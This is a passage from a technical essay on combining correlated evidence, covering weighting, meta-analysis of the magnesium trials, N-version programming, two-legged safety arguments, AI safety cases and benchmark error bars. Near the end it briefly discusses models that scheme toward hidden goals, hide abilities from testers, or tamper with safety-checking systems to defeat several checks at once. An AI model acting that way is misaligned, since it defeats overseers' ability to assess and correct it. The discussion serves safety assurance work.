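| 0.2 | 2.78 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sources are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.1, which might be hard to detect, no number of sources is worth more than ten independent ones. The four lifetime methods had an average correlation of about 0.47, so if they had been equally good, they would have been worth about 1.7 independent methods.

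Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the general case of jointly normal errors. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to fewer independent ones, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds the same ceiling of 1/ρ for experts who state probabilities.

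Duplicated evidence does no harm if the covariance matrix accounts for the duplication. Valassi and Chierici give an example in which one of three measurements has a weight of 0.9. When they replace it with two measurements that are almost perfect copies of each other, each copy gets a weight of 0.45 and the combined result stays at 100.00 ± 2.45. Treating the copies as independent would have counted the same evidence twice.

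### When the correlation is unknown

Lyons and colleagues could simulate their experiment, but many people who combine evidence can't. They often assume that shared errors are 100% correlated, because this sounds cautious. Valassi and Chierici show that it is cautious only while all the weights remain positive. For two sources with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, where σ₁ is the smaller, the variance of the best average rises with the correlation until ρ = σ₁/σ₂, and then falls. With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the most cautious correlation to assume is therefore 0.5. At a correlation of 1, the formula gives a variance of zero, as if the answer were known exactly.

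They illustrate the problem with four invented measurements of how often a certain type of collision occurs. Three of them have errors from background events, of 10, 40 and 3. Assuming that these errors are fully correlated gives a combined value of 101.3 ± 12.8, with a weight of −12% on the measurement with the largest background error. The background contributes only 2.0 to the combined uncertainty, less than in any of the three measurements it affects. Leaving out the measurement with the negative weight gives 108.2 ± 13.4. The supposedly cautious assumption therefore lowered the stated uncertainty and moved the answer by about half a standard deviation.

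Valassi and Chierici suggest several remedies for cases where nobody can work out the correlations. One is to remove the source with the most negative weight, recalculate, and repeat until all the weights are positive. Another is to cap each covariance at the smaller of the two variances. Nisius objects that a cap can also make the result look more precise, and gives an example in which it lowers the standard deviation from 1.04 to 0.98.

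Nisius prefers to vary the assumed correlation for one cause of error at a time, within a plausible range, and see how much the result changes. For the top quark mass, reducing each correlation to zero in turn produced a combined shift of 0.26 GeV. A single cause of error accounted for 0.23 GeV, so its correlation is the one most worth investigating.

When there are no data on the correlation, people can try to judge it. In *Assessing dependence*, Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000) found that correlations people stated directly varied less than those derived from other kinds of questions. Training and experience with the variables also helped somewhat.

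#### Non-negative weights

Some economists reject negative weights for a different reason. Economists often merge several outcomes into one index, such as a wealth index based on ownership of cows, cars and televisions. If cows get a negative weight, a programme that increases ownership of every asset can appear to reduce wealth. Lau (2026), in *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes*, found 23 articles in five leading economics journals that used weights from an inverse covariance matrix to merge outcomes into an index.

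Lau proposes weights that are never negative and add up to one, chosen to minimize the worst-case mean squared error (the variance plus the square of the bias). The method allows every source to be biased. Lau applied it to a study of whether cash payments in Ghana affected social distancing during the pandemic. The study's original index used principal component analysis, which can also produce negative weights. That index showed an effect that was significant at the 1% level, although none of its six outcomes did. This was partly because the outcome with the largest negative effect had the most negative weight, so it pushed the index up. With Lau's weights, and no assumptions about which outcomes were better measures, the effect was smaller and not significant even at the 10% level.

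Nisius and Lau reach opposite conclusions because they have different data in mind. The physicists' measurements all estimate one number, so a difference between two of them is evidence about their errors. In Lau's data, a difference between cow ownership and television ownership may reflect the household itself rather than error. AI safety evaluations are usually closer to Lau's case, since benchmarks often measure different kinds of harm. If a benchmark had a weight of −0.33, a 3-unit rise in the harm rate it implies would lower the combined harm rate by about 1 unit. An evaluator would need very good evidence about the shared error to justify a negative weight like this.

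#### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection, a method used in target tracking, gives a variance that is large enough whatever the correlation. It multiplies the two inverse variances by fractions, ω and 1 − ω, before adding them:

V = 1 / (ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²)

Each source's weight is its share of the sum in brackets. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and ω = ½, the weights are again 0.8 and 0.2, but the stated variance is 1.6 instead of 0.8. If the errors were perfectly correlated, the true variance would be 1.44, so the stated variance would still not be too low.

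V is smallest when ω = 1, which puts all the weight on the better source. (When each source estimates several quantities at once, such as a position in two dimensions, a mixture can do better.) Hall (2021), in *Ellipse Combining with Unknown Cross Ellipse Correlations*, gets the same answer by finding the positive correlation that makes the combined result least certain. For standard deviations of 1 and 2, that correlation is 0.5, which gives the weaker source zero weight.

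If nothing is known about the correlation between two sources, the cautious choice is to report the better one alone. Adding the weaker source with a weight of 0.2 could reduce the variance from 1 to 0.8 or raise it to 1.44. The weaker source is still useful as a check on the better one.

### The cost of estimating weights

Even weights calculated from data on past errors may not be worth using. Economic forecasters have long found that a plain average of several forecasts often beats one weighted by each forecaster's record. They call this the forecast combination puzzle.

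Part of the explanation is that the estimated weights contain errors. Suppose the weights are estimated from T past cases whose true values later became known. With n sources, only n − 1 weights need estimating, because the weights sum to 1. If the errors are roughly normal and T is much larger than n, errors in the weights increase the variance of the combined estimate by a fraction of about (n − 1)/T. With five sources and 40 past cases, the increase would be about 10%.

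Equal weights avoid the error added by estimating the weights, and they are nearly as precise as the best weights when the sources are similar. For two sources with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 and a correlation of 0.5, the best possible variance is 0.87, and the plain average has a variance of 0.91, about 4.5% higher. Estimated weights would need roughly two dozen past cases to do better than the plain average. For an AI evaluator, each case would be a model with a known rate of harm in deployment.

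Equal weights are a poor choice when one source is clearly much worse. With standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.5, the plain average has a variance of 1.75, compared with 1 for the better source alone. A reasonable compromise is to exclude sources that are obviously poor and give the rest equal weight.

Estimated weights can also cause bias when a source's estimated variance depends on its own result. In Lista's example, two identical experiments record 4 and 16 events, and the variance of each count is roughly equal to the count itself. The natural estimate is the average, 10, but inverse-variance weighting gives the lower count four times as much weight and produces 6.4. To correct this, Lista recalculates both variances from the combined value and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Here the two variances become equal after one step, and the estimate returns to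 10. Lyons and colleagues made a similar correction when they calculated all four uncertainties as if each method had found a lifetime of 11.

Adding more sources does not necessarily remove this bias. Guerre and Wang (2026), in *Aggregating many estimators using estimated weights*, study averages of a growing number of estimates, each from a separate group within a large data set. They show that the link between the estimated weights and the estimates can bias the average, which limits how many estimates can be combined before the usual confidence intervals stop being valid. Like the total-variance rule, their proposed weights use one variance for sampling noise and another for real differences between groups. They prove that these weights work well in large samples whether or not the groups differ, but the proof assumes independent errors across estimates and so does not cover shared errors.

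## Magnesium for heart attacks: when adding variance rewards the wrong studies

Medical statisticians use a version of the total-variance rule in meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one estimate. The rule works well when studies differ at random, but it can mislead when the weaker studies share a bias, as probably happened with trials of magnesium for heart attacks.

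### The random-effects average

Cairns and Prendergast (2021), in *Extending the coefficient of variation for measuring heterogeneity following a meta-regression*, describe the two standard models. The fixed-effect model assumes that every study estimates the same effect, so each study gets a weight of 1/vᵢ, where vᵢ is its sampling variance. The random-effects model allows the true effect to differ between studies:

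Yᵢ = β + γᵢ + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is a study's result, β is the average effect and εᵢ is the sampling error. The new term, γᵢ, is the difference between the true effect in that study and the average, which might arise because its patients were older or its doses higher. It averages zero and has variance τ² (tau squared), so the study's weight is 1/(vᵢ + τ²).

This weight has the same form as the engineers' weight, but the engineers estimated a separate prediction variance for each mode, while τ² is the same for every study. Adding the same amount to every variance makes the weights more equal. If two studies have sampling variances of 0.01 and 0.25, the ratio of their fixed-effect weights is 25 to 1. With τ² = 0.2, the total variances are 0.21 and 0.45, and the ratio falls to about 2 to 1.

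This is reasonable if effects vary at random. A huge study may measure the effect in its own setting almost perfectly, but β is an average over many settings, so small studies done elsewhere still add information.

Statisticians estimate τ² from the disagreement between the studies. The most common method, which DerSimonian and Laird published in 1986, starts by adding up the squared distance of each result from the fixed-effect average, divided by that study's sampling variance. With k studies and no real differences between them, this total, Q, should be about k − 1. Any excess goes into τ²:

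τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (S₁ − S₂/S₁)

S₁ is the sum of the fixed-effect weights and S₂ is the sum of their squares. If the formula gives a negative value, τ² is set to zero. Squaring the distances removes their direction, so small studies that all err the same way can produce the same τ² as studies that differ at random.

### The magnesium trials

In laboratory experiments, magnesium can limit damage to heart muscle and make dangerous heart rhythms less likely. In seven small trials pooled in 1991, 25 of 657 patients who received magnesium died, compared with 53 of 644 who did not. A larger British trial, LIMIT-2, reported results for 2,316 patients in 1992. Within 28 days, 90 patients who received magnesium had died, compared with 118 who did not. That is a reduction of about a quarter, although the confidence interval ran from a halving of deaths to almost no difference. In 1993 Yusuf, Teo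 and Woods published a paper whose title called magnesium "an effective, safe, simple and inexpensive intervention".

The next trial, *ISIS-4* (ISIS-4 Collaborative Group, 1995), was far larger, with 58,050 patients in 1,086 hospitals. Within five weeks, 2,216 patients in the magnesium group had died (7.64%), compared with 2,103 in the control group (7.24%). The difference favoured the control group but was not statistically significant. In the same month, *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) drew lessons from magnesium, which had been described as an "effective, safe, simple" treatment but wasn't one.

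*The interpretation of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* (Shrier, Boivin and colleagues, 2008) pooled the trials in order of publication. Each result is an odds ratio, the odds of dying with magnesium divided by the odds without it, so a value below 1 favours magnesium. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Trials pooled | Patients | Fixed-effect odds ratio | Random-effects odds ratio |
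|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 3,685 | 0.64 (0.52–0.79) | 0.66 (0.53–0.81) |
| First 20, including ISIS-4 | 63,047 | 1.02 (0.96–1.08) | 0.65 (0.48–0.87) |
| All 23 | 69,505 | 1.01 (0.96–1.07) | 0.75 (0.61–0.92) |

Before ISIS-4, the two methods gave similar results. ISIS-4 showed no benefit and supplied nearly all of the patients in the second row, yet the random-effects average hardly changed.

Shrier and colleagues also gave these results to eight researchers with experience of such reviews. After 20 trials, five agreed that magnesium had been shown to be beneficial and three disagreed. Four would have recommended it and four would not.

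### How the small trials gained weight

The fixed-effect and random-effects results differ in the same way in the most complete review of the trials, *Intravenous magnesium for acute myocardial infarction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2007). Across the 22 trials that reported early deaths, the fixed-effect odds ratio was 0.99 and the random-effects odds ratio was 0.66.

Their published death counts are enough to reconstruct the weights. Meta-analysts average the logarithms of odds ratios, and on that scale the formula above gives τ² ≈ 0.067. This value reproduces both published averages. The table shows how the weight is divided among the trials, with the four largest listed separately.

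| Trials | Deaths | Odds ratio | Fixed-effect share of weight | Random-effects share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIS-4 | 4,319 | 1.06 | 74.9% | 18.4% |
| MAGIC (2002) | 947 | 1.00 | 15.1% | 17.4% |
| Zhu (2002) | 235 | 0.64 | 4.0% | 14.6% |
| LIMIT-2 | 208 | 0.74 | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| The 18 smaller trials | 185 | 0.41 | 2.5% | 35.4% |

(Li and colleagues give ISIS-4 a fixed-effect share of 71.65% because they used a slightly different formula.)

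A random-effects analysis gives the 18 smaller trials together almost twice the weight of ISIS-4, although they recorded less than a twentieth as many deaths. No trial can have a weight above 1/τ², which is about 15 here. ISIS-4 is already at 14.7, so ten times as many patients would have made almost no difference to its influence.

If the true effect is zero, the smaller trials' odds ratio of 0.41 is entirely error. That error lowers the fixed-effect average by about 2% and the random-effects average by about 27%. The disagreement between the small trials and ISIS-4 increases τ², which is added equally to every trial's variance. This moves weight from ISIS-4, the most precise trial, to the small trials. In the footbridge example, by contrast, a large mismatch reduced the weight of the mode that had it.

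### Missing trials as a shared error

One likely cause of the small trials' bias is selective publication. A small trial with a disappointing result may never be published, while a trial with 58,050 patients will be published whatever the result.

If a treatment does nothing and journals publish only the trials in which it appears to help, the published results will be wrong by an average of 0.8 standard deviations, assuming normally distributed errors. For small trials with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the average published odds ratio would be about 0.67. For trials as precise as ISIS-4, the same selection would produce an average of about 0.975.

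Every published trial has passed through the same filter, so the trials share a bias that adding more small trials does not remove. The filter also makes the published trials agree more closely, because the unfavourable half of the results is missing, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. In the ten trials that Shrier and colleagues pooled before ISIS-4, only an estimated 21% of the variation was beyond what chance would produce. Selective reporting by AI developers could have a similar effect on published safety evaluations.

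The evidence for missing magnesium trials is indirect. Li and colleagues plotted each trial's result against its size and found few small trials with unfavourable results, but they did not search for unpublished ones. Poor methods may also have contributed. In 13 trials that did not report whether staff could foresee which treatment the next patient would get, the odds ratio was 0.61. However, among trials with adequate safeguards against this, the fixed-effect average (1.02) still conflicted with the random-effects average (0.74).

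Another approach is to start out sceptical of large benefits. The ISIS-4 group argued that moderate or negligible benefits were much more plausible than extreme ones, so a striking result from about 1,000 patients deserved less trust than an equally significant one from 100,000. Li and colleagues describe an analysis that built this scepticism into a random-effects model. It found no significant effect of magnesium on deaths, whether or not the ISIS-4 data were included.

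### Was the treatment too late?

Defenders of magnesium argued instead that ISIS-4 gave it too late. Magnesium may protect heart muscle at the moment when blood flow returns, and Li and colleagues cite a suggestion that the benefit disappears if magnesium is started more than 15 to 45 minutes later. *Long-term outcome after intravenous magnesium sulphate in suspected acute myocardial infarction* (Woods and Fletcher, 1994) reports that doctors in LIMIT-2 started magnesium before any clot-dissolving drug. In ISIS-4, they generally started it after the first hour or so of clot-dissolving treatment. If timing matters this much, the trials measured different effects, and ISIS-4 should not overrule the others.

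The ISIS-4 group replied with results from their own trial. Among the about 23,000 patients who entered within six hours of their first symptoms, the death rate was slightly higher with magnesium (7.9%) than without it (7.6%). Among patients who received no clot-dissolving drug, the death rate was 9.3% with or without magnesium. This reply is strong but incomplete, because blood flow can return without drugs and a patient treated within six hours may still have been treated too late.

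The MAGIC trial tested the idea more directly. *Magnesium in Coronaries (MAGIC)*, a summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, says the trial was designed to give magnesium the best chance of working. The trial assigned 6,213 high-risk patients to early magnesium or a placebo, and 475 died with magnesium and 472 with the placebo. Li and colleagues concluded that timing did not plausibly explain the conflict.

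Dose is harder to rule out. The odds ratio was 0.59 in trials that gave less than 75 millimoles of magnesium in the first day and 1.04 in trials that gave more. But the high-dose group includes both ISIS-4 and MAGIC, so the effect of dose is hard to separate from that of trial size. Li and colleagues thought it implausible that magnesium would work at low doses but not at higher ones, though they left the question open.

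### Spurious precision

With magnesium, the fixed-effect average did better because the most precise trial was also the most trustworthy, which is not always the case. *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research* (Irsova, Bom and colleagues, 2025) examines cases in which the reported standard errors are misleading.

In observational research, the standard error depends partly on the researcher's choices. A study of teachers and test scores, for example, has to allow for pupils in the same class or school having similar results. Different ways of doing this give different standard errors, and a researcher who wants a statistically significant result may prefer a smaller one.

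Suppose the true effect is 1 and two studies estimate it as 0.4 and 1.6, each with an accurate standard error of 0.5. Their unweighted average is 1, which is correct. The first result is not significant, so its author finds a method that reduces the reported standard error to 0.4/1.96, or about 0.2, just small enough for significance. Neither estimate has changed, but inverse-variance weighting now gives the first study 86% of the weight, and the average falls to 0.57.

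In practice, a single choice often changes both the estimate and its standard error. Irsova and colleagues simulated researchers who could replace an important control variable with a less relevant one, which made the estimated effect larger and its standard error smaller. They tested seven ways of averaging the results, including several meant to correct for selective publication. As the opportunity for this manipulation grew, the weighted methods became more biased, eventually more so than the plain average. Even modest manipulation of the standard errors caused problems.

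Their proposed correction, MAIVE, relies on sample size, which is usually harder to manipulate than a standard error. It first fits a line that predicts each study's reported variance from its sample size N:

reported variance = ψ₀ + ψ₁/N + error

It then replaces the reported variance with the value on the line, ψ₀ + ψ₁/N. The main version drops inverse-variance weights. It plots the studies' results against their predicted variances, fits a curve, and estimates what a study with no sampling variance would have found.

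MAIVE removed most of the bias in the simulations. Irsova and colleagues also applied it to 239 real meta-analyses, mostly in economics, in which sample size strongly predicted the reported variance. In 71% of them, MAIVE's estimate was closer to zero than that of a standard correction. This does not prove MAIVE's estimates are more accurate, because the true effects are unknown. A better test used psychology experiments that several laboratories had later repeated. When MAIVE's conditions were met, it reduced the standard correction's bias in 75% of cases.

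MAIVE needs at least about ten estimates, and preferably many more. It also fails if researchers choose their sample sizes according to the effect they expect.

Irsova and colleagues point out that the random-effects method gives a plain average when τ² is extremely large. More equal weights help when the apparently precise studies are the biased ones, and do harm when the small studies are. The stated variances alone are not enough to determine which studies are biased.

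### Several results from one study

Some studies report several related results, such as the effect of one treatment on the same patients after one month and after six. A meta-analysis that counts these results as independent studies overstates the evidence. Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, calls double counting a more serious problem than missing studies and gives examples from leading medical journals.

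Robust variance estimation is a common solution when nobody knows the correlations between the results. It first calculates a weighted average as usual. It then finds how far each result is from that average, multiplies each distance by the result's weight, and adds up these products within each study before squaring:

V = Σ (sum of weight × distance within a study)² / (sum of all weights)²

The outer sum runs over the studies. Suppose one study reports two results, each with a weight of 1 and each 2 units above the average. Treating them as independent would add 2² + 2² = 8 to the numerator. Adding the differences before squaring gives (2 + 2)² = 16, which allows for a possible shared error. The method needs many independent studies to be reliable, because each study contributes only one squared sum.

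This corrects the stated uncertainty but leaves the average unchanged. It also measures how far each study's result is from that average, so it cannot detect an error that all the studies share.

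## Duplicate software and two-part safety arguments: when separate checks fail together

Many safety checks give pass-or-fail results, which engineers can't average, so they use two or more checks in the hope that one will catch what another misses. An extra check helps less the more often it misses the same faults as the others.

Suppose two checks each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ. Then

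P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

To see why, we can score each check 1 if it misses the fault and 0 if it doesn't. Each score has variance p(1 − p), and their covariance is P(both miss) − p². Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation, and rearranging gives the formula.

If each check misses with probability p = 0.1 and the misses are independent, both checks miss with probability 0.1² = 0.01. At a correlation of 0.5, that probability is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, more than five times as high. Correlation increases it by a larger factor when misses are rare. If p = 0.001, a correlation of 0.5 makes a joint miss about 500 times as likely as it would be under independence.

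### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams write separate programs to the same specification. A computer runs them all on each input and uses the majority answer. If the programmers make different mistakes, the majority should nearly always be right. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

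Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

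The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was about 0.0007. However, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs.

Knight and Leveson used each program's failure rate to calculate how many joint failures to expect if the programs failed independently. Their test statistic, z, is the difference between the observed and expected numbers, divided by the standard deviation of the number expected by chance. A z above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level, and z was 100.51. That value corresponds to about 126 expected joint failures, so joint failures were ten times as common as independence predicts.

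The gap was much wider for some pairs of programs. In a million tests, one program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. Independent programs with those failure rates would fail together about twice, but these two did so 325 times. The correlation between their failures was still only about 0.22.

Voting did help. The published counts imply that in an average group of three programs, at least two would fail together on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have had about 1 such failure in a million.

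Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not just when it is zero.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who promoted N-version programming, and three former students said that the experiment's programming process was casual, its testing inadequate and its problem too small. They pointed to a UCLA study in which six teams wrote a flight-control program in six languages. Among the 82 faults that the UCLA researchers removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical.

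Knight and Leveson responded around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults does not test independence. They found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested independence. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, while theirs was 6, and it prescribed algorithms, which left the programs less room to differ.

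According to Knight and Leveson, a later NASA experiment reached the same conclusion as their own. It ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs, and its team included John Kelly, one of the critics. Eckhardt and colleagues reported the results in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

Knight and Leveson objected to relying on N-version programming for extreme reliability, such as the US requirement that critical aircraft systems fail at most about once in a billion hours (about 114,000 years). They did not say the technique was useless. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at that level of reliability.

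The question has become relevant again because language models have made programs easy to write. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, reports that people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program. If one model writes all the versions, they may share more mistakes than the 27 students' programs did.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs can fail together even if their programmers never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others.

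Let θ be the proportion of programmers whose programs would fail on a given input. If two programmers work separately, the probability that both their programs fail on that input is θ². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence gives only the (average of θ)² part. The variance of θ is the extra term, ρp(1 − p), in the earlier formula, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

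Suppose that 1% of inputs each cause 10% of programs to fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. An average program then fails on 0.1% of inputs. If two programs failed independently, both would fail on one input per million. The actual rate is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, or 100 per million, although the correlation between their failures is only about 0.1.

Eckhardt and Lee also worked through an invented distribution of difficulty that they considered reasonable, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. They needed 17 programs to bring the failure rate of the majority vote below one in a billion, while the formula that assumes independence gives 5. Adding programs can even make the vote less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to get an input wrong if most programmers would fail on it.

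Keeping teams apart prevents them from copying each other, but it doesn't make the hard inputs any easier. A second check is most useful if it tends to fail on different inputs from the first.

### Arguments with two legs

Bloomfield and Littlewood extended the idea from programs to safety arguments in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. A two-legged argument supports one claim with two lines of reasoning. One leg might be testing and the other formal verification, a proof that a program meets its specification.

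Each leg depends on an assumption. Testers need an "oracle", a way to tell whether each answer is right, and a faulty oracle can miss failures. Verification needs a correct specification, because a program can follow a wrong specification perfectly.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a probabilistic model of an argument with these two legs, for the claim that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. An assessor starts with probabilities for whether the oracle and the specification are correct, including the probability that both are wrong. The assessor also has beliefs about the system's likely reliability, which are more pessimistic if the specification is wrong.

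The assessor then learns that the system passed all n tests, that the verification succeeded, or both. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the claim is false, which Littlewood and Wright call the doubt. If the oracle is correct, a system with failure probability s passes all the tests with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. The model assumes that every system passes the tests if the oracle is wrong, and that every system passes verification if the specification is wrong.

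Littlewood and Wright varied the number of tests, the probability that each assumption was true, and the covariance between the two assumptions. In their most encouraging example, the doubt is 0.12 with either leg of the argument alone and 0.045 with both.

The stated covariance in this example is 0.075, which would mean that the assumptions tend to be false together. But the printed probabilities have a covariance of −0.075, and only those probabilities reproduce the figure of 0.045. The table recalculates the example with other covariances. In every row, the specification has a 65% chance of being correct and the oracle a 50% chance.

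| Covariance | Chance that both assumptions are false | Doubt: testing only | Doubt: verification only | Doubt: both legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.075 (published example) | 10% | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 17.5% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.069 |
| +0.075 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.091 |

The doubt from each leg alone hardly changes, but the doubt from both together doubles. Multiplying the two separate doubts gives about 0.015, which is too low in every row. Even unlimited failure-free tests would leave a doubt of 0.047 in the published example, because the oracle might still be wrong.

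### When good news lowers confidence

In another of Littlewood and Wright's examples, the assessor starts out 80% confident in the claim. Successful verification alone raises this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure, on their own, raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is only 96.7%, so adding the successful verification to the tests makes the doubt almost 90 times as large.

The main cause is the assumption that every system passes verification if the specification is wrong. In this example, the assessor thinks that if the specification is correct, only about 1% of systems are perfect and imperfect ones almost never pass. A system therefore has about a 1% chance of passing if the specification is correct and a 100% chance if it is wrong. Passing verification after the tests raises the probability of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%.

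This matters because the assessor expects a system built to a wrong specification to be unreliable. If the specification is wrong, the oracle probably is too, and under the model's assumptions a wrong oracle passes everything, so the tests provide little reassurance.

Littlewood and Wright suggest that effects like this could still occur under a milder assumption about verification, and in this example they would. If only one system in ten passed verification against a wrong specification, the doubt would still be about nine times as large as with the tests alone.

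They concede that some of the beliefs in the example look unrealistic and leave open whether real experts would reason their way to this position. They also looked for the reverse case, in which favourable tests reduce the confidence gained from verification, but could not find one.

### How legs differ from averages

In a weighted average, one source's error can cancel another's when one is too high and the other too low. Errors can't cancel this way between two legs of a safety argument that support the same claim. The greatest danger is that both legs rest on false assumptions, so the probability of this matters more than the strength of either leg alone.

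A strong correlation can sometimes make an average more precise, as with the two kitchen scales. In a two-legged safety argument, a positive correlation between the assumptions only makes a joint failure more likely. An extra source never increases the variance of an average with the correct minimum-variance weights, but an extra leg can reduce confidence in the argument, because its result may change the assessor's view of the assumptions.

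The legs of a safety argument have the advantage of not needing a common scale. A benchmark, a red-team report and an audit could each support the claim that a model is safe enough to release, without anyone converting the results into harm rates. The assessor still has to judge how likely they are to be wrong together, for instance because the same AI model graded the benchmark and reviewed the audit evidence.

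### Safety cases for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists red-teaming, benchmark comparisons and explanations of a model's internal workings among the kinds of evidence a safety case can use.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence in part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It required seven components to hold. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply, so 95% confidence in the claim requires about 99.3% confidence in each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

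A second method adds the components' doubts. If each component has a doubt of 0.7%, the overall doubt is at most about 5%. Barrett and colleagues write that this method also assumes independence, but the limit holds whether or not the components are independent.

They acknowledge that the components are not really independent, because the same team and budget may be responsible for detecting attacks, revising the safety case and shutting down the model. Positive correlation helps here, whereas it hurts an argument with two legs. Suppose two components each have a 0.1 chance of failing. A correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that both hold from 0.81 to 0.855, which helps if the claim needs both. It also raises the chance that both fail from 0.01 to 0.055, which hurts if either would have been enough. Assuming independence is therefore too pessimistic for a chain of necessary steps and too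 optimistic for a set of backups.

Barrett and colleagues suggest giving extra credit to two pieces of evidence that rely on sufficiently different mechanisms. When dependence matters, they also recommend Bayesian networks, the type of model Littlewood and Wright used. Someone would still have to supply the probabilities, and AI developers have little data on how often two safety tests are wrong together.

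*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of an argument that a model is unable to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals of its own. The reviewers assessed how strongly tests of stealth and tests of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) supported the argument. If the testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, both sets of results would look too reassuring.

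Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. They note that attacks on the assurance infrastructure, the systems used to check safety, are a risk. An agent that could tamper with these systems might defeat several checks at once. Barrett and colleagues recommend that safety cases identify the simplifications they rely on and explain why each is close enough to the truth for the decision at hand. A safety case that treats two legs of its argument as independent should therefore justify that simplification.

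## Benchmark suites: precise scores with common flaws

The usual calculation of a benchmark's sampling error leaves out part of the noise and can't reveal flaws that several benchmarks share.

### Calculating the identification variance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. Scores then vary for two reasons: some items are harder than others, and the model may answer the same item differently each time. If evaluators run each of n items K times, the variance of the average score is

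(V_items + V_runs / K) / n

V_items is the variance of the items' true failure rates, and V_runs is the average variance between runs of the same item. Extra runs reduce only the second part. (*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the term "prediction noise" for that part, which is unrelated to the engineers' prediction variance.)

The formula assumes independent items, but items often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. As with correlated sources, the variance is then 1 + (m − 1)r times as large, where m is the number of items in each group and r is the correlation between scores within a group. For DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that allowing for the groups raised the standard error (the standard deviation of the average score) from 0.44 to 1.34.

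The choice of grader adds another error. The example below combines all of these errors for a 520-item benchmark on which a model gives harmful answers 5% of the time. The items are 104 harmful requests, each phrased in five ways, and the correlation within each group of five phrasings is 0.5. V_items is 0.0275 and V_runs is 0.02. Graders differ in strictness, so their average scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

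| Calculation | Variance (squared percentage points) | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run per item, items treated as independent | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Four runs per item | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Four runs, allowing for groups | 1.88 | 1.37 |
| Four runs, allowing for groups and one grader's strictness | 4.13 | 2.03 |
| The same with three graders | 2.63 | 1.62 |
| The same with one grader and ten times as many requests | 2.44 | 1.56 |

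Three graders reduce the error almost as much as ten times as many requests, and they can mark the answers that evaluators already have.

Differences between graders are large. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI graders mark 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' average strictness made up 43.8% of the score's variance. Another 29% came from graders reacting differently to particular items or to the wording of the prompt. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test scored with an answer key instead of a grader, about 80% of the variance came from the items.

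In this study and another on political labels, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than the full one. An inverse-variance weight based on the usual standard error would be about 4.5 to 11 times too large. Messing estimates that using three graders and three prompt wordings instead of one of each would cut the safety benchmark's standard error by 49%.

Finding a mistake that all the graders make requires answers whose correct labels are already known.

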